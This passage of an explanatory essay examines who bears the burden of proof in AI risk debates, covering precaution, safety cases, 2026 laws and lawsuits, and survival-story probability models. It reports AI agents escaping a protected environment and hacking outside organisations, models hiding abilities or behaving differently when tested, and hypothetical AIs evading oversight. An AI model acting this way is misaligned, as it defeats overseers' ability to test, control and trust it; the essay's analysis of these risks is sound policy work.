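The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more cheerful conclusion from uncertainty in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will lead to, just as nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to. He therefore recommended responding to detailed stories of doom with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He distrusted people who argue themselves into worrying, because he thought destruction is easier to describe than a flourishing future, so they get gloomier the longer they talk. He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

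Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they had no idea what was going to happen.

Alexander tried three versions of Cowen's argument and found a problem with each. The first is that disasters that kill everyone are so rare that people should assume this one won't happen, but there is no record of what alien starships or superhuman AIs usually do. The second gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but anybody can lengthen the list, and the outcomes needn't be equally likely. The third treats a danger that nobody has proved as having zero probability.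 Alexander says doctors reasoned this way early in 2020, when they announced that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people.

These replies are convincing, but Alexander is wrong to add that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule leads to contradictions, as does giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by every date. He reached his own estimate of the risk, 33%, by thinking about the question.

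Cowen also had a second argument, which the starship example doesn't address. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI and might as well get something in return. If that is right, caution about AI won't restore the earlier stability. But the argument doesn't show that the uncertainty is equally dangerous with and without AI. Cowen also expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-term prediction he had said nobody can make.

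### An argument from a 1% chance

In 2026 the philosopher Richard Chappell offered a minimal argument for worrying about AI, aimed at people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing in principle prevents it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
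3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
4. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control of their future.
5. So AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

He asked anyone who rejected the conclusion to say which premise was false, which is a fair way to shift the burden of production.

The main objection came from an AI researcher who rejected the second premise, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the prior probability for any particular one is far below 1%. The critic held that today's language models could not raise that probability much because they lacked abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. The critic compared the excitement to that of the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas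 of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. Nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer until a century later. The critic added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden of proof falls on the person who makes them.

Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when progress has already been surprising and some experts think it may be close. He also stressed that giving something a 1% chance is very different from predicting it. Lovelace's contemporaries could have allowed for rapid progress while being 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

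Chappell has the stronger argument in this exchange, because he is defending a chance of only 1%, and AI's recent progress makes a much lower figure hard to justify. Another commenter guessed that the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years was one in ten million. The reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* applies to this guess. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the commenter's view of AI is badly wrong, and the risk of extinction is 1% if it is wrong, then the total risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times the guess.

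But the argument leaves open how much anyone should do. The 1% is the chance of superintelligence, not of extinction. If "can't be confident that humanity would survive" means a 10% chance of dying out, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. That would justify the $10 billion programme but not come close to justifying the ten-year pause, if only people alive today count. Chappell says the form of the response needs further discussion.

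The critic also objected that, even if the 1% figure were right, companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, and nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist. The claim about research is too strong, because researchers have found dangerous behaviour in present models and tested ways to reduce it. It is much less clear whether such work would also restrain a superintelligence, and the people who want money for the work should give reasons to think it would.

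## Who must prove what before an AI system is built or released?

A person can stay undecided about AI risk for years, but a company with a finished model must either release it or hold it back. If nobody has shown the model to be either safe or dangerous, a regulator needs a rule for whether it can be released. Such a rule is a presumption, and people were arguing about which presumption should apply to new technology long before they argued about AI.

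### Precaution and its opposite

In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to define the precautionary principle. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. An appendix on environmental justice from California's environmental agency, CalEPA (2016), records supporters' complaint that chemicals were usually presumed safe until the public proved them dangerous.

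The philosopher Max More proposes the opposite rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He argues that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that those who want to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. He thinks supporters of precaution imagine the worst a technology could do and assume that restricting it will do no harm. For example, he says campaigners against pesticides worried about cancer from tiny residues but apparently never considered that restricting pesticides might cause more cancer. He thinks people today would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely. He also compares the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction that nobody has to justify to a court.

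More's examples are technologies whose dangers people could discover and reduce through use. Early X-ray workers suffered burns and cancers, and doctors learned to limit the dose. People can learn this way only if some of them survive the mistake. More gives priority to preventing irreversible harm, but he would consider restrictions only where the harm is both severe and significantly probable. This would rule out precautions against an improbable extinction however little they cost, contrary to the rule of comparing expected loss with the cost of precautions.

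The Wingspread text assigns the burden of proof but doesn't set a standard of proof, which can matter more than who bears the burden. A developer who has to show only that a model is probably harmless may have an easier task than a regulator who has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it's harmful.

### The case for making developers prove safety

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, as for any other product. He argues that they should show their AI will be safe whatever it learns and however people use it. He admits that this is a very high standard and compares it to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. He writes that the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior".

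That leaves developers with one standard that nobody can meet and another so weak that a model would pass it by behaving safely once in a thousand times. People keep pit bulls without proof that the dogs are safe to everyone, relying instead on leads, muzzles and the owner's liability for bites. But a dog can do only limited harm, and Yampolskiy thinks there is no such limit on the harm a superintelligence could do.

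Specialist teams run tests called evaluations to find out whether a model can do dangerous things. Akash Wasil had heard people say that companies should be free to release a model as long as these testers found nothing wrong. In *Shifting the burden of proof* (2023), he objected that a dangerous model might hide its abilities and that the science of testing might not improve fast enough to catch it. Developers also have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside testers do, so they can produce the evidence more easily.

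Shifting the burden of proof to companies could keep more dangerous models from being released, but it could also block safe ones. Suppose companies finish 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Outside testers flag 80% of the dangerous models and never flag a safe one. If companies may release any model the testers don't flag, they release all 950 safe models and 10 dangerous ones. Now suppose companies must instead demonstrate that a model is safe, and they succeed for 60% of the safe models and, by mistake, for 10% of the dangerous ones. They then release 570 safe models and 5 dangerous ones.

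The second rule keeps 5 dangerous models off the market but also holds back 380 safe ones, or 76 for each dangerous one. It is the better rule if one dangerous model does more harm than 76 safe ones do good. That is plausible if "dangerous" models are ones that could start a pandemic, but not if they are only rude to customers.

Wasil compares AI systems with medicines. In the United States, a drug company has to test a new drug in several phases and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The comparison is good partly because the FDA doesn't require a drug to be harmless. Chemotherapy makes most patients ill, but the FDA approves it for people with cancer because the benefit to them outweighs the harm. A drug company can therefore meet its burden of proof for a stated use and group of patients.

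The comparison with drugs is weaker on timing. A drug in a warehouse harms nobody, but the attacks during AISI's test in July 2026 happened while researchers were still evaluating models, so a proof of safety required only at release may come too late. Wasil suggests that a full system would also review training runs before they start. At that point there is no model to test, so a developer would have to argue from earlier models and from its plans.

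Some advocates would stop the work at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The ban would not cover all AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* expresses hope that AI tools will help solve pressing problems.

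The first condition imposes a burden of proof, and its standard is demanding because a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the ban in place by staying unconvinced. The second condition requires public consent rather than proof. The public could refuse to live with superintelligence even if every scientist agreed it would be safe, just as a patient can refuse an operation that all her doctors recommend.

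### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries meet a burden like the one Wasil describes with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 explosion of the *Piper Alpha* platform killed 167 people. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why its precautions are adequate, and the regulator can reject the argument.

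Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot won't help anyone make a biological weapon. It divides this claim into smaller ones that a critic can check separately:

1. The model doesn't know enough to help. The evidence is that biologists tried to get useful instructions from it and failed.
2. If it did know enough, filters would block the answer. The evidence is that a hired team spent months trying to get past them.
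3. If someone got past the filters, staff would notice and close the account. The evidence is a series of rehearsals.

For an AI that might act on its own, the company could make a similar case by arguing that the AI can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The argument that it can't do serious harm was the easiest to support when models were weak, but it is failing as they improve, because current models can break into computer systems. The events at AISI, where the unsanctioned behaviour went on for three days before anyone noticed, are a reason not to rely on safeguards without rehearsals. The argument that the AI wouldn't try is the hardest to support, because models' answers in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests were a poor guide to their behaviour.

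Testing alone can't establish that a failure is very rare. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say the model fails less than about once in 1,000 times. Even this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. A model that fails once in a million requests would still fail 100 times a day if it handled 100 million requests daily.

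Aircraft makers must meet a much stricter standard. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To prove this through test flights alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Engineers instead work out how often each part fails and how many backups would have to fail along with it. Nobody can yet do the same for a neural network, because nobody understands its parts well enough. Wasil admitted that there was no concrete answer to what evidence would show that a model is safe. He suggested that a nearly full understanding of how the model makes decisions, which researchers still lack, might be enough.

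A good safety case today can support a limited claim, such as that a particular model with particular safeguards adds little to the risk of a biological attack this year, but not the claim that a superintelligence would be safe. Writing a safety case is still useful because critics can see which step in the argument is weakest.

### When nobody can meet the burden

Opponents reply that this kind of burden amounts to a ban. Food companies have made the same complaint about the precautionary principle. *The Precautionary Principle: An Impossible Burden of Proof for New Products* argues that regulators who apply the principle to new ingredients end up demanding conclusive proof that the ingredients are harmless, which nobody can supply for any food.

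The objection applies to anyone who demands proof that AI is safe in general, which Yampolskiy himself doubts is possible. Reasonable demands for a safety case escape it, because a developer can meet them for some uses though not for others, and so do the people who signed the 2025 statement, because they openly ask for a prohibition. But anyone who wants a ban should defend it as a ban, including its drawbacks, and not present it as an ordinary request for evidence.

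A second objection is that delay also harms people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Such cars still sometimes kill people, but a regulator who compares them with the drivers they replace may conclude that keeping them off the road kills more. This comparison is clearly the right test for cars. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, which has no existing counterpart, though one can still ask what people would lose by waiting.

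The burden of proof can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers in California and New York have reduced this problem by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, this also exempts small companies with dangerous models from those duties.

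### Who benefits from the warnings?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, thinks large companies gain from the whole discussion. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to keep asking for more research. In the terms of this debate, they left the burden of proof on their critics and kept raising the standard of proof.

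He argues that AI executives do something new by talking up the future dangers of their products, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that some executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none observed it. By that September, the president of the European Commission was repeating their language about extinction and praising the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he says, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

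The sequence of events suggests but doesn't show that the talk of extinction caused the weaker law. Swoboda and colleagues looked for this kind of distraction and found little sign of it. The argument also concerns the speakers' motives, and a self-serving warning can still be true. Kayser-Bril has a stronger argument when he points out that the executives didn't act as though they believed the warning.

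Yampolskiy uses tobacco to make the opposite point. He compares AI researchers who deny the risk, and whose careers depend on the work continuing, to cigarette companies that said smoking was safe. The two comparisons can both be right about different people. Together they are a good reason not to let the industry decide the question alone, whether it is offering reassurance or raising alarm. But they don't show who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who distrusts the companies could conclude that they should have to prove safety, or that their predictions of doom deserve no weight.

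### What the law required in late 2026

None of the American state or European laws described here requires a developer to convince a regulator that a frontier model (one of the most capable) is safe before releasing it. These laws mostly impose a burden of production, which means the developer must present its plans and risk assessments but can release the model even if a reader finds them weak.

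| Law or case | Who must show something | What | To whom | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers | That they have a safety framework and have assessed catastrophic risk | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | No set level of safety |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers | Much the same, plus who owns them | The public and the Department of Financial Services | No set level of safety |
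| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers | That they complied with the framework rules | An independent auditor | Substantial compliance |
| EU AI Act | Makers of models with "systemic risk" | That they have tested the model and reduced its risks | The EU's AI Office | State-of-the-art testing |
| San Francisco lawsuit | The plaintiffs | That the companies' practices are unlawful | A judge | More likely than not |

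Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties that California's SB 53 places on developers. A developer must publish its framework for managing risk, post a report before it releases a new model, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least a billion dollars of damage. An analysis for the California Assembly calls this a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. If a company breaks the law, the state's attorney general has to bring the case against it.

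New York's final RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main differences are in reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a developer has 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer must also file a statement before it develops or runs a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, so a developer could complete it truthfully without knowing whether its model was safe.

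Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an auditor every year who has no other financial interest in the company. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor must have access to unredacted material, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. This holds the company to its promises but doesn't test whether its systems are safe. The company writes the framework itself, so one with a lax framework could pass the audit every year. It can also change the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

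Illinois also covers some of what happens before release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement at least applies to the right period, given where the incidents of July 2026 took place.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended starting with transparency. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, he wants companies to disclose what they know first, so that lawmakers can use that evidence to write stricter rules that aren't mere "safety theater". Transformer objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within a year or two, which leaves governments little time to write those rules. The objection is strong against Amodei, but someone who expects slower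 progress can accept the plan, provided that somebody specifies in advance which disclosures would justify stricter rules. Otherwise lawmakers can keep asking for more research, as the cigarette companies did.

The European Union's AI Act places more of the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a company that disagrees must present arguments against this. The maker of such a model must test it by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The maker doesn't need permission to release the model, but the European Commission can have it withdrawn afterwards. The AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies,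 according to a Euronews report cited on the same site as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### The suit to stop frontier development

Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois and New York laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

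This is the kind of proceeding that More found missing from the precautionary principle. The people who want the restriction have gone to court and accepted the burden of proving that the companies' conduct is probably unlawful, for instance because it creates a public nuisance. California law also requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property, which is presumably why these groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

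Much of their evidence is the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements easily meet a burden of production, and the companies will find it awkward to call them baseless. They are weaker as proof, because companies list remote dangers in securities filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. If Kayser-Bril is right that executives exaggerate for advantage, their warnings are also poor evidence of danger.

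The 25% figure could help either side, depending on what the plaintiffs have to prove. It is too low if they must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but it would be far more than enough if they must show that the companies are probably imposing an unreasonable risk on the public, since no engineer could open a bridge with those odds. The plaintiffs also cite harm that has already happened, including an incident in July in which, they say, hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. Past events are easier to prove than future ones, but a judge could respond by ordering better security instead of a halt.

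Eight states sued OpenAI in October. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they seek to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The states would carry the burden of proof at trial, but if they won, OpenAI would carry it afterwards. Because nobody can currently guarantee alignment, a judge who read "ensure" strictly could treat the order as a ban. Florida has asked for a milder order that would require only outside oversight of new models. OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

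The companies also face a suit for being too cautious. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust claim that four of them harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. Here too the plaintiffs have to prove their case. The two suits don't strictly conflict, since a company may slow down without agreeing with its rivals to do so.

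### Can resilience avoid the dispute?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put less weight on stopping or certifying models. They expect AI to transform society but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. They also want to reform institutions rather than merely protect them from change.

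Investing in resilience avoids part of the argument over AI risk. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether an AI or a human hacker brings down the network, so its managers can prepare without first settling how likely a rogue AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. People who disagree about that risk can therefore support the same budget for different reasons.

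Institutional reform is more likely to reopen the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, which may delay drugs that AI helps to discover, and ask whether computer simulation could speed up testing. But a regulator who accepts simulations in place of some human trials changes what a drug company must prove, and patients' groups will reasonably want evidence that the simulations are reliable.

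The approach also depends on the prediction that AI will not soon begin to improve itself rapidly. If it does, defences that take ten years to build will arrive too late, so people may fairly ask the approach's supporters to defend the prediction. Kapoor and colleagues accept this burden. They test whether AI agents can do open-ended research and plan to repeat the tests with better models. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Success on such tests would be an early warning only if the tests detected the ability before the companies' own AI researchers had put it to use.

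Resilience also wouldn't protect people from everything that advocates fear. Backup systems and better security help against an attack that society can survive and recover from, but much less against a superintelligence that can plan around them, if one is possible. Companies will also keep finishing models while a government strengthens its hospitals and power grids. Under the laws of late 2026, they may generally release a model once they have filed the required documents, unless someone else can show a court or regulator why they shouldn't.

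## Can the burden be split, premise by premise?

People who argue about AI risk can divide the burden of proof by premise, much as a court can divide it within a single case when a defendant pleads self-defence. An advocate supports each premise her argument needs. A sceptic who thinks she is wrong says which premise is false and supports that claim. A sceptic who is unconvinced only has to say which premise he finds weak, so that she knows what to defend.

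### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten humanity's survival. They look a few thousand years ahead, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction too. If humanity survives, one of the premises is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

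- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They write that this approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who must explain how humanity will survive, not just criticise stories of doom. They then raise difficulties for each way of surviving.

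A technical plateau looks doubtful because AI keeps improving and companies keep putting money and talent into it. Even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to run much of the economy and many weapons. Some sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that companies will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles matter more over decades than over thousands of years. The objection about planning now looks weak even in the short run, because AI already completes long programming tasks.

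A ban would require governments to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its profits and trust their rivals to do the same. Accidents might persuade them, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the use of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years, and no ban prompted by an accident has lasted that long yet.

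Alignment requires less than people may think, because an AI that cared only about pure mathematics might have no interest in harming anyone. But it would still need electricity and computers, which people also want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. If it went into space and left everyone alone, companies would resume work on an AI more useful to them.

Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a dangerous AI gets past the people watching it. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. AI could help people improve their safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the safeguards to fall behind new abilities from time to time, and one such period could be enough for a dangerous AI to get through.

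### From stories to a probability

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Then:

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of numbers:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
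|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, and the strong optimist's is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times as high.

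Given the difficulties they raise, Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens to keep the risk at or below 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The formula is equally demanding for the most pessimistic advocates. To reach a 95% chance of destruction, an advocate can give each of the four stories only about a 1.3% chance of success. Many people who think 90% is too confident for each story should think the same of 1.3%.

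### Is the list complete?

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only four stories, and they leave readers to add others. One candidate is that companies build extremely powerful AI but find it too expensive to use widely, which is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban. If the moderate optimist gives this fifth story a 50% chance too, the risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If he instead combines the original four into two, "AI stays weak" and "AI is powerful but harmless", and gives each 50%, the risk rises to 25%. If someone gives every story 50% because she has no idea, her answer depends on how many stories she lists, so she needs a reason for each figure.

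The stories may also fail together. Suppose a man has four ways of getting home from work: the train, the bus, a taxi or a lift from a colleague. On nine days out of ten, each has a 20% chance of failing him. On the tenth it snows, and each has a 90% chance of failing. Overall, each fails 27% of the time, so his wife might put the chance that he gets stuck at 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%. The right figure is much higher:

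(0.9 × 0.2⁴) + (0.1 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 6.7%

A very rapid improvement in AI could have a similar effect, because governments, alignment researchers and overseers might all run out of time. The formula allows for this if people use conditional probabilities. A strong optimist's 90% for oversight must apply to a world where the science was easy, no ban held and the AI turned out hostile, which is a much bolder claim than being 90% confident in oversight today.

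Helping one story to succeed can make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should think about how to use accidents to win support for one, and may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies liable after accidents to licences that prevent them. This strategy would mean accepting probable deaths for a ban that might never come, so anyone who recommends the strategy also has a heavy burden of proof.

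### Does a sceptic have to pick one?

A sceptic can be fairly confident that humanity will survive without relying on any one story, just as the wife can be confident that her husband will get home without knowing how. If the sceptic gives each of the four stories a 70% chance of holding after the others have failed, the risk that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. It would be unfair to make him choose one story and then treat its weaknesses as a refutation of his whole view.

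It is fair to ask him for the four rough figures if he says the risk is tiny, but he doesn't have to explain how the next few thousand years will go just to say he isn't convinced.

The approach also shifts less of the burden than Cappelen and colleagues suggest. Because destruction requires all four stories to fail, an advocate who uses their formula to argue for catastrophe must give some reason to think that the science will succeed, that no ban will hold, that the AI will be hostile and that nobody will be able to stop it.

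### Long chains of premises

People on both sides complain that the other side's prediction needs too many things to happen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant it calls Yael, who was worried about AI and in 2023 summed up some of the best arguments on both sides. Yael put one of the sceptics' arguments as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and one from the worried side as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive".

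Suppose someone breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and thinks each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a sceptic splits each step in two and the first person gives each of the twelve 80%, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7%, even though nothing about AI has changed. The estimates should have gone up when the steps became smaller, because two equally likely halves of an 80% step must each be about 89% likely.

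A single chain of premises can also understate a risk by leaving out other routes to the same result. For example, a burglar may seem unlikely to get into a house if he has to climb the fence, get past the dog and force the back door, but he can skip all three steps if the front door is open.

Advocates can use the same trick to make survival look unlikely. If an advocate lists ten problems that people must solve to survive, and the woman gives each a 90% chance of being solved, survival comes out at only 35%. She has now put catastrophe at 26% and survival at 35%, which leaves 39% unaccounted for, so she should revise her figures until the two add up to 100%. Anyone who offers a long chain should be willing to write out the opposite chain and check the two totals in the same way.

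### What the two sides disagree about

The burden can be divided only if people can find the premises they disagree on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for these premises in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-interview show on which many guests discuss AI. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

They sort premises into five types:

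- **factual:** what is or was the case
- **forecast:** what will happen
- **causal:** what brings about what
- **definitional:** what a word covers
- **evaluative:** what is good or bad

Two language models separately extract each guest's conclusions and premises, including premises the guest left unstated, and a third model compares their work and produces a final version. The models then pair optimists with pessimists, check whether their conclusions conflict, and look for the premises that clash. A clash counts as a "root" if it doesn't depend on another clash.

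On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments. Causal claims made up about 40% of the roots and forecasts about 26%, well above their shares of the premises (29% and 11%). Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, and values made up 11% of the roots. The guests therefore disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what it will lead to, and much less about its present state or whether extinction would be bad. If that is typical, the burden of proof on both sceptics and advocates is mostly to support their forecasts and causal claims, many of which evidence could in principle settle.

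To test the method, Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students extract the arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then judge the models' versions. At least one student had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments in the November 2025 output. With improved output in June 2026, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check the later step of deciding which premises clash. The podcast guests also aren't a random sample of people with opinions about AI.

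One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a sceptic, and Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can first build systems as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they go. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first discovering a general principle of safety. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even though that software could rewrite itself.

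The models found seven clashes between them and traced these to three roots:

1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
2. If some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them before the damage is permanent?
3. People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that record apply to a danger that allows no second chance?

The separate premises are much easier to work on than the question "Is AI dangerous?", and they make clear which claims each side must support. LeCun needs evidence that progress will be gradual and that friendly systems could defeat hostile ones. Yampolskiy needs to show that a failure of control would be permanent, since people recover from most software bugs.

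The reconstruction also shows a gap that the three questions miss. Yampolskiy's premises support the conclusion that nobody can *guarantee* safety for ever, while LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. Both can be true, just as an engineer can consider a bridge's risks manageable without being able to guarantee that it will never fail. Yampolskiy therefore needs a further premise about how likely a failure is, and LeCun can't answer him just by pointing out that perfect safety is unnecessary.

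Some pairs disagree about more than technology. In the models' analysis, the dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky stems partly from disagreement over whether arguments for catastrophe can be tested at all.

### Eight weeks of argument

Sceptics and advocates have also tried to find the crucial premises by talking to each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

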